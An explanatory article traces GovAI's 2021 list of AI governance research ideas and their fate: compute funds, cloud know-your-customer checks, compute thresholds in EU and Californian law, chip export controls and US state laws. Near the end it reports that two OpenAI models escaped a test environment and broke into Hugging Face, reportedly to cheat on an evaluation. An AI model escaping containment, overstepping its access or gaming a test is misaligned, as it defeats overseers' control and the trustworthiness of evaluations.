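# "Some AI Governance Research Ideas": the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2021 list of open questions

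## What was the list, and who used it?

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* lists 18 research ideas in that field. Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier collected the ideas from colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at the University of Oxford, and published the list on 3 June 2021 for junior researchers looking for a project. They asked for ideas in "longtermist" AI governance, which gives great weight to effects on the far future. Much of the list therefore concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

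GovAI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute since 2018, was about to leave the university. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance of a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. In a July 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI explained that the centre's standing at Oxford depended on Dafoe holding a dual appointment, which the university would not allow. Independence would also reduce administration and better suit a group whose members mostly worked elsewhere. The announcement invited people who wanted to work on AI governance to get in touch, and linked them to Anderljung and Carlier's list. In *GovAI Annual Report 2021*, Garfinkel credits Anderljung, Carlier and the head of operations with much of the work on the transition, during which GovAI raised $3.8 million.

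The field's main guide at that point was Dafoe's three-year-old *AI Governance* (2018), which divided research into three clusters: the technical landscape (what AI can do, how fast it is improving, how safe it is), AI politics (how firms, governments, the public and researchers deal with one another over it) and ideal governance (which institutions people would build if they could choose). GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* called the agenda "the most comprehensive attempt to date" to orient researchers. Dafoe acknowledged that, with this breadth, the text could feel like a "firehose" of questions, that a newcomer might need several months to get up to speed, and that nobody should expect strong advice on what to work on first. A student with one summer free could not do much with a question such as how likely great powers are to give up enough power to a global inspection agency to avert an arms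 race in AI.

### What Anderljung and Carlier put together

The 2021 list consisted of smaller, separate ideas. Anderljung and Carlier asked people at GovAI for them and published each one under its writer's name, as that person's view alone. They said the ideas were not ranked and made no strong claim that these were the top priorities. They also did not promise that the ideas were original, but where they knew someone was already working on a topic, they tried to say so in the text and to contact that person before publishing. Some projects would take a few months and others a whole PhD. They listed seven other sources for readers who wanted more, with Dafoe's agenda first.

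Anyone who wanted to pursue an idea could write to GovAI, which might find them a mentor, advice or collaborators. The compilers also wanted to hear from people who planned to work alone, so that two researchers would not unknowingly do the same project. At first people used an online form, which still appears in the copy of the list on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk. The compilers later replaced the form with GovAI's general email address in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

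Fourteen of the ideas stand alone and four concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Sorted roughly by the kind of work they call for (several mix methods), they look like this:

| Kind of work | Ideas |
|---|---|
| History | Waqar Zaidi on US nuclear strategists; Ben Garfinkel on past fears about nanotechnology; Jeffrey Ding on military accidents in which the software worked as designed; Alex Lintz on how regulation and self-governance affected each other in young industries |
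| Economics | Anton Korinek on AI and inequality; Anderljung on bubbles and "AI winters"; Anderljung on what a country gains from a national champion |
| Chinese-language sources | Ding on nuclear safety in China |
| Interviews | Toby Shevlane on why NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, made authors discuss the impact of their work |
| Policy design | Anderljung on whether strict Californian AI rules will spread; Anderljung and Lintz on companies' self-governance; Shevlane on what DNA synthesis can teach about controlled access to AI models; Anderljung's four compute ideas |
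| Mapping opinion and forecasting | Garfinkel on common "memes" about AI; Anderljung on mind-reading technology |

Seven people wrote the list. Anderljung wrote eight entries alone, including the four on compute, and a ninth with Lintz. Half the list therefore reflects one person's interests, making it less representative of GovAI than its seven contributors would suggest.

Several entries grew out of their writers' existing work. Korinek proposes applying a model from a paper with Katya Klinova to particular products, such as warehouse robots or customer service chatbots. Shevlane was writing a book chapter on controlled access to AI models and wanted someone to look closely at the biology. Anderljung was studying whether EU rules on AI would spread abroad, and California was the obvious place to study alongside the EU. This was an advantage for junior researchers, since the person who posed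 the question knew the literature and could say what was missing, but it also meant that many of the projects extended someone else's work.

The entries vary widely in detail. Garfinkel's on memes is two short paragraphs, while Anderljung's on compute providers (the companies that make AI chips or rent out computing power) covers routes to regulation, possible backlash and the risk that customers move abroad. Contributors acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. Anderljung, for example, named two people who "likely have much more useful information than I do" about California. Some projects would not suit a beginner. Ding's question about China's nuclear forces needs someone who reads Chinese and can compare the safety cultures of two secretive establishments, and Ding quotes a foundation's programme officer who called it "a really tough research area". Anderljung thought a PhD in a relevant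 field would help with the project on mind-reading technology, and warned that the subject might be full of information hazards, meaning findings that could do harm if they spread.

### One entry in full: the nuclear strategists

Zaidi's entry is the first on the list and the most complete example of its format. Zaidi, a historian, had just written a GovAI report with Dafoe on the failed attempt in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control. For the list, Zaidi asked what kinds of civilian experts advised the US government on nuclear strategy between 1945 and the end of the 1950s, how and how much they changed policy, and what would have given them more influence.

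Zaidi thinks a researcher could answer the question from published sources, though a visit to American archives would help. Zaidi sorts the literature into three parts. The first is histories of nuclear strategy, such as Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, which are plentiful but mostly don't examine the strategists' impact in depth. The second is a growing body of work on the strategists, studied either individually (there are biographies of Thomas Schelling, Bernard Brodie and Herman Kahn) or through RAND, the think tank where much of the work was done. The third is insiders' accounts, most prominently Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*. Zaidi names eleven people to study and suggests looking beyond RAND to organizations like the Hudson Institute. The material is scattered, and Zaidi expects the new insight to come from connecting it.

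The intended lesson is about the list's readers. Like the nuclear strategists, AI governance researchers in 2021 were outsiders with ideas about a dangerous technology who hoped governments would listen. If the strategists changed policy, there is some reason to think AI governance researchers can too, and the details would show which routes work. If the strategists changed little despite their fame, the case for a career in AI governance research is weaker.

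How far the lesson applies depends on how similar the two groups are. One obvious difference is that RAND began as a US Air Force project, so it had a client inside the government from the start, while GovAI relied on philanthropic grants. Zaidi also leaves a harder problem of method to whoever takes on the project. When a government does what a strategist recommended, the advice may have caused the decision, or officials may have already wanted the policy and welcomed an expert who agreed with them. Published recommendations look the same in both cases. The archives would probably matter most for telling the cases apart, because that requires evidence of what officials believed beforehand.

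One LessWrong reader thought the list lacked a present-day version of Zaidi's question. Interested in "the ordinary work of lobbying", this reader wanted to know whether the effective altruism movement had lobbyists who knew how to put persuasive people and ideas in front of officials. Another reader recalled hearing that a lobbying offshoot of the Centre for Effective Altruism had once got its draft language into an AI bill, but had no details. In the California entry, Anderljung asks how tractable it is to improve legislation, but none of the 18 ideas is a study of how lobbying works.

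The main objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was to the phrase "behaves in a socially responsible way". Anderljung and Lintz had asked what a person in control of Google should do to make sure the company behaves this way even as technology changes radically. A commenter found the phrase far too weak, because companies already use "social responsibility" for the good works they do on the side, and because it gives no sense of how much care a firm would need if it were the first to build transformative AI. The reply was that "socially beneficial" might be better, but that proposals might benefit from using the language of corporate social responsibility, since the term was already widely used. The commenter still wanted wording that would put AI research in the same class as the Manhattan Project, and later suggested "stewardship". Both had a point, since they had different audiences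 in mind. A familiar phrase may get a proposal a hearing inside a company, but it may also lead the company to treat the proposal as part of its charity work.

### Evidence of use

Zaidi's problem of telling influence from agreement also applies, on a small scale, to the list itself. Responses to the form would be the most direct measure of its influence. Michael Aird, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, liked the idea of the form and wrote under the post that he would be interested to hear how many people filled it in "and how much good stuff came from that". The reply was only a hope that the list would be helpful. Nobody appears to have published a number since. Garfinkel includes the post among GovAI's public work for 2021 but doesn't say how many readers responded.

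The remaining evidence of the list's use is links to it. Apart from GovAI's own July announcement, the forum records 15 links to Anderljung and Carlier's post, the latest from November 2023. Seven come from comments, one from a cross-post, one from a translation, and six from separate posts, including GovAI's annual report. That is a small number, but the field was small too. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term, and referred readers to the list for examples of open questions.

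Other links were weaker. *Humanities Research Ideas for Longtermists* (Lizka, 2021), which appeared six days after GovAI's list, mentions Garfinkel's idea about memes in a footnote. The footnote calls GovAI's list a "research agenda", despite the compilers' disclaimers.

Students met some of the ideas through Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches them in choosing research topics. Its *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2022) arranged suggestions by academic discipline and quoted the list's entries on memes, compute funds (public schemes to give researchers computing power), nuclear strategists and nanotechnology, alongside questions from Dafoe's agenda, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Legal Priorities Project and others. This is good evidence that the list reached its intended readers in a form they could use, but it doesn't show whether any of them wrote a thesis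 on one of the four entries.

The best-documented user of the list is Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who spent the summer of 2021 on a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. That September, Heim published *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim 2021), a four-part series. He put about 300 hours into the project to find out whether the topic suited him, and kept it deliberately broad. *Transformative AI and Compute* reviews the literature, updates older data on how much computation AI systems had needed, and discusses what the trend meant for forecasts and for governance.

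Heim and collaborators gathered figures for 57 AI systems dating from 1957 to 2021. Their main result was that, for the 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021, the compute used in the final training run of leading systems doubled every 6.2 months. In 2018, an OpenAI analysis that also began with 2012 had put the doubling time at 3.4 months. Compute grows by a factor of more than 11 in a year if it doubles every 3.4 months, and by a little under 4 if it doubles every 6.2 months.

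In the third part, on governance, Heim cites Anderljung and Carlier's list for the claim that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, and refers readers to it for research questions. Heim also thanks Anderljung and several others in the acknowledgements for input and discussion.

The details suggest that the list didn't lead Heim into this research. Heim credits Michael Andregg, one of the fellowship's two mentors, with the nudge towards AI hardware. The dataset behind the growth rate is dated 19 June 2021, sixteen days after the list came out, and five people compiled it. The growth rate answers none of the 18 questions, since Anderljung's compute entries are about what governments and companies should do, and Heim was mostly measuring. So the list gave Heim an argument to cite and a source to refer readers to. The conversations with Anderljung may have mattered more, but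 nothing on record connects those conversations to the form or the offer of mentorship. By August 2022 the two were colleagues. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, Anderljung introduced a team of three, with Heim as its specialist in compute governance.

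## What did it ask about computing power, and what happened?

Anderljung's four entries on compute rest on the argument that powerful AI systems will probably need huge amounts of compute in the near term, and that governments can control compute more easily than talent, ideas or data. Large data centres are hard to hide because they take up space and draw a lot of electricity. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines used to make them, so rules for those companies affect almost everyone who trains a large model.

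Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), with Anderljung among the 19 authors, developed the argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They added that compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse someone a chip, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is published. It is also quantifiable, meaning that outsiders can count chips and measure what they can do. Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards projects they favour, and to enforce rules. The suggestions range from requiring cloud companies to report large training runs to a cryptographic lock that several parties would have to open before a risky run could begin. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect. In a summary for GovAI's website, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim,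 Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this point "healthy".

*AI governance and strategy*, a later list of research questions by Barnard and Robertson, questions whether chips are what holds labs back. The cost of computation has only recently put frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) beyond the reach of fairly large firms. Only a few labs led the field even when many firms could have afforded to compete, so something other than compute must have kept the rest out. The reply is that compute doesn't have to be the scarcest input, only one that no lab can do without. This is a good argument for monitoring chips, since even the most talented lab needs them and can be detected that way. It gives less support to policies meant to hold a rival back, because a rival with good ideas and few chips can look for ways to need fewer.

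### Public compute funds

Some researchers had called on governments to set up compute funds, either by giving researchers cloud computing credits or by building public data centres. The US Congress had already provided for a task force on a national research cloud, which became the National AI Research Resource. Supporters said academics could not afford the compute for cutting-edge research, and that the public needed them to do such research, partly as a check on corporate labs.

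Anderljung asked why a government should hand out compute when it could hand out money and let researchers choose. One reason is that buying in bulk is cheaper. Another is that academics may underspend on compute, because their universities make it hard to buy or because funders would rather pay for graduate students than spend millions on computing. But academics may also be spending sensibly, since their careers depend on citations and another postdoc may bring in more of them than a large training run would. Companies have different reasons to run expensive experiments, such as improving their products and attracting staff. If academics are spending sensibly, free compute alone won't make universities competitive with corporate labs.

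The task force reported in January 2023 and proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, with contributions from other agencies and from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the Trump administration backed the project in its AI Action Plan, and the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre for it. The pilot gives researchers computing time, data and access to models, so it provides no comparison with cash grants, and Anderljung's question is still open. The reliance on corporate contributions also weakens another argument on the list, that public funds might reduce the power of compute providers.

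### Compute providers as a point of control

The next entry was on whether compute providers should take more responsibility for how customers use their machines. Anderljung thought this would push providers to build useful systems, such as the Know Your Customer checks banks use to establish who their clients are. It might also provoke a backlash from providers, slow AI development or intrude on privacy, so Anderljung suggested starting with small, clear cases. The most developed proposal came from unpublished work by Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher. Under Avin's "sliding scale", an actor's duties would grow with the compute it can use. Actors with a lot of compute would have to report how they use it, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks.

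Customers might respond by moving. In early 2021 Amazon Web Services dropped Parler, a social network that people had used to organise the storming of the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host, SkySilk. Anderljung expected such moves to be a large problem and thought they strengthened the case for global coordination. But SkySilk was a Californian company, not a Russian one as the list says. Parler had moved to a more lenient host in the same country, and a legal duty on all American hosts could have prevented that. The case is therefore weak evidence that regulation drives customers abroad, though it is good evidence against relying on each provider's own terms of service. A frontier developer would also have more trouble moving than a social network, because it needs thousands of specialised chips. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lennart Heim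 on the compute governance era*, Heim suggested selling those chips only to countries that enforce the same rules.

Egan and Heim (2023) described how the checks could work in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into total operations without looking at the customer's code or data. When a customer approaches a set threshold, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its real owners, and ask in general terms what the compute is for. It would report customers that match a government description of high risk, for example because the source of their money is unclear or they want far more compute than current leading models need. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the amount of compute used for GPT-4, which would have affected only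 a handful of models at the time.

Banking also shows two ways reporting rules can fail. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits to stay below the limit. An AI developer could similarly split a project between several cloud companies, and competition law may stop those companies from sharing information. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

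The US government took up part of the idea. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the department proposed a rule in January 2024. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly placed duties on model developers, using compute to decide which models are covered. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26.

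A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. The two examples below are close in size to Llama models that Meta released in 2024.

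| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |

These laws measure the compute used for each model, whereas Avin wanted to measure how much an actor can use. A company that trains ten different models of the smaller size uses 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the larger model took, but none of its models crosses the EU's threshold. Avin's scheme would place heavier duties on that company. Biden's order similarly required reports from owners of very large computing clusters, as well as from developers of very large models, but that requirement lapsed with the rest of the order.

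How many models will a fixed threshold cover as training runs grow? Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a forecast, which Iyngkarran Kumar led during a GovAI fellowship. They assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that released models take 40% of it for training in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90%. Running this simulation 1,000 times gave a median and a 90% range for each year:

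| Threshold | Models above it by end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every true count fell inside the predicted range. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. The counts also differ from the number of models the law covers, because some models will never be sold in the EU and companies that modify someone else's model may have their own duties.

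A regulator could keep the number of new models covered each year from growing by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would take in about 15 new models a year through 2028. Whether that is better depends on where the danger comes from, because a model that is dangerous for what it can do does not become safer when someone trains a bigger one.

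Falling costs make this choice harder. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the price of using models, but better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train one to a given standard. Regulators therefore have a reason to raise the threshold, since the number of large models is growing, but also a reason to lower it, since small models are becoming more capable.

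Heim and colleagues reply that the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from a few companies that governments can watch. This is a good answer for dangers that appear first in the most capable models, because it gives regulators time to find such a danger and prepare before developers with less compute can reproduce the capability. But it doesn't stop the capability from spreading, and it doesn't address specialised systems that never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. In the podcast interview, Heim accepted that controlling compute mainly gains time.

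Another difficulty is that training thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model. Developers now get better results by using more of it, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the example uses as much compute to process 45 trillion tokens as it did in training. Ord (2025) warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in this compute could "derail" governance by training thresholds, though the effect would be less clear if labs used the extra compute inside training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that smaller models can match larger ones this way, so people who want to avoid a company's safeguards may turn to a freely downloadable model and run it for longer. GovAI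 also studied the shift, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Defenders of thresholds always expected other measures to be needed too. Kumar and Manning describe thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement in the literature on that role, with separate rules for how people run models. Avin's approach would handle the change better because it counts an actor's chips whether they are used to train models or to run them.

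### China's access to chips

In 2021 China could not make the most advanced chips and had to import them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted the US and its allies to preserve this dependence by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the US to consider blocking chip sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators and companies working with the military.

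Anderljung thought the US should use this power sparingly, at least at first. Most of its value lay in keeping the US and China dependent on each other, which discourages conflict, and in letting the US and its allies track where chips went. But Anderljung expected US policymakers to find it "very difficult not to over utilize the tool", which would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. Anderljung acknowledged that this might be too pessimistic, since the US had let the Soviet Union buy some supercomputers during the Cold War.

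In October 2022, the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole, and it tightened the rules in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the trend since then as expansion "in fits and starts". In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export chips to much of the world. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Later in 2025, it approved sales to China of a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter of 2026. By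 November, Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

That same month the US closed a gap that Anderljung had pointed out in 2021: export controls covered chips but not their use through the cloud. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Exporters also need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department called the change a "logical extension" of its existing controls.

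"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running continuously at 40% of their top speed, these would take about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model above and almost four years to train the 400-billion one. The limit is low compared with what frontier developers use. It is closer to Avin's idea than the EU or Californian thresholds are, because it concerns access to computing capacity rather than the size of any one model. The rule also requires data centres to find out where their large customers' parent companies are based, which is a narrow form of Know Your Customer check.

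The 2026 rule is broader than what Egan and Heim recommended. They wanted licences for large amounts of compute going to companies on a US government blacklist, while the rule applies to every company with headquarters in China. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, arguing that China would build its own or go elsewhere, and that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time but cannot take back an exported chip. The rule may also be open to the evasion they described, because it adds up capacity within one data centre or a linked group of them, and a customer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

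Anderljung's guess was mostly right. The US restricted sales to the whole of China from the start and never promised to exempt Chinese companies doing civilian work, although Anderljung had hoped it would. It held back twice in 2025, at least once after industry and allies had pushed for it, but the restraint did not last. Anderljung had also worried that export controls would tie compute governance too closely to national security and make global agreements harder. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

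The effect on China's chip industry is harder to judge. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts say that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. That matches Anderljung's prediction, but the Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in presenting the controls as self-defeating. China had also invested heavily in chipmaking before 2021, so growth since then does not by itself show what the controls caused.

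### Providers as political actors

The last entry, which Anderljung credits to Jade Leung, proposed studying which providers have the most influence, how they see their responsibilities, and whether they welcome or resist regulation. Nobody appears to have published the full study. Egan and Heim covered a small part of it, noting that Microsoft had called for Know Your Customer rules and that the biggest cloud companies could easily afford to apply them.

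Events at Nvidia suggest that the answers can change quickly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during a board investigation. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that the board then created a standing committee on national security and export controls, and that the company's trade compliance staff now answer directly to it. A Beijing analyst told them that the change might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law requires.

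## What became of its other questions?

### Will there be a California Effect for AI?

The best-known example of the California Effect is car emissions. California set stricter limits than other US states, and manufacturers often found it cheaper to build one compliant car for the whole country than to run two production lines. Anderljung asked in 2021 whether Californian AI rules would spread in the same way. That would depend on whether California acted early, was stricter than other places, could enforce its rules, and regulated things that companies couldn't simply move out of the state. It would also depend on whether companies sold a separate version of their products in California.

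Anderljung's EU study, with the economist Charlotte Siegmann, was already under way, so it doesn't count as a result of the list. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished between a de facto effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They gave five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely:

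- The market is large, and multinational firms serve it.
- The rules are stricter than elsewhere.
- The regulator can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Keeping two versions of the product is expensive.

The cost of keeping two versions of an AI system depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge. A company can switch off a label on AI-generated images country by country, but a requirement that changes a basic feature of the system may force the company to maintain two sets of technology.

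Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both effects for parts of the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems would cover an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Of these systems, they thought companies would probably also sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker management systems outside the EU, but not credit-scoring systems, whose markets are more regional. They thought the US was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU, but said Californian rules might influence federal ones.

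California's main test was SB 53, the law behind the 10^26 threshold, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before and asked a group of experts for a policy framework. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law also protects whistleblowers and calls for a public computing cluster, a state version of the compute funds on Anderljung's list. In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

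New York used California's law as a model within three months. Its legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with California's exact wording. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that Capitol News Illinois describes as modelled on the other two.

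| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Revenue above which the heavier duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
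| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

This is strong evidence of a de jure effect, but it differs from the one Anderljung described. In the car example, strict rules spread and standards rose, whereas New York weakened a stricter bill to bring it closer to California's text. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been: a first violation now costs up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois then went further than California by adding audits. California's law has so far worked as a template that other states can make stricter or weaker, and its wording has probably mattered more than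 its strictness.

The de facto effect is harder to measure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers deploy the same models across the country. The burden of keeping two versions supports this view, since a developer trains a frontier model once and it would make little sense to test it for dangerous capabilities only on behalf of Californians. But the leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them, so a nationwide framework doesn't show that California changed anyone's behaviour. Better evidence would be a company that had no framework until the law required one, or that strengthened its framework nationwide to satisfy California.

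### Congress and the states

The federal government could end the experiment by overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the idea returned that autumn as a possible clause in the annual defence bill, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A week later Governor Hochul signed New York's law and said that it created "a unified benchmark" with California's (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and by June 2026 states were increasingly passing the kind of rules Trump had warned them against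 (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

The bills of 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains, the draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state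 laws but went much further than California. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

Congress could therefore apply California's approach nationwide and override California's law in the same act. The House draft comes closest to this, since its central duty resembles the one in SB 53. The resemblance doesn't prove that SB 53 influenced the draft, because companies and governments were discussing catastrophic risk well before SB 53. Illinois has tried to protect the audit requirement it added by letting developers comply through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. That condition would have little effect if a federal law expressly overrode it.

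Anderljung asked whether people concerned with the far future should engage more with Californian regulation. The record so far suggests that they should, because people who influenced one bill in California also influenced laws in New York and Illinois.

### Does self-governance delay regulation or prepare it?

Lintz asked how companies' rules for themselves affect the rules governments later impose. The example was Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about content. Such a body might satisfy regulators enough to keep them from intervening, make the company want regulation so that its competitors face the same constraints, or give regulators something to learn from. Lintz suggested studying these possibilities through the history of young industries, including cases of deception such as tobacco companies' efforts to obscure the link between cigarettes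 and lung cancer.

AI has since become an example of lawmakers learning from what companies were already doing. Anthropic published the first major safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a framework from January 2026, less than two and a half years after Anthropic published its own.

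They also inherited its weaknesses. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this design, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to write test procedures into a statute, but a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Illinois's auditors may be able to expose a vague framework, but they will also have trouble finding that a company has breached it.

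OpenAI's behaviour partly fits Lintz's idea about competitors. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems and thought the costs could create a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

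The moat argument has a gap, because the framework duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Small start-ups would bear the new costs only if California lowered that threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does find that smaller developers' models may need further legislation. A simpler explanation for OpenAI's change of position is an incident a month before the request. Two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and had delayed research. A company that has just paid for safeguards has a commercial reason to want rivals to pay too, and it may also have learned that the safeguards are necessary. Kimura thought both could be true.

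California sued OpenAI in November 2026, so the company's request did not keep the state away, if that was its aim. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

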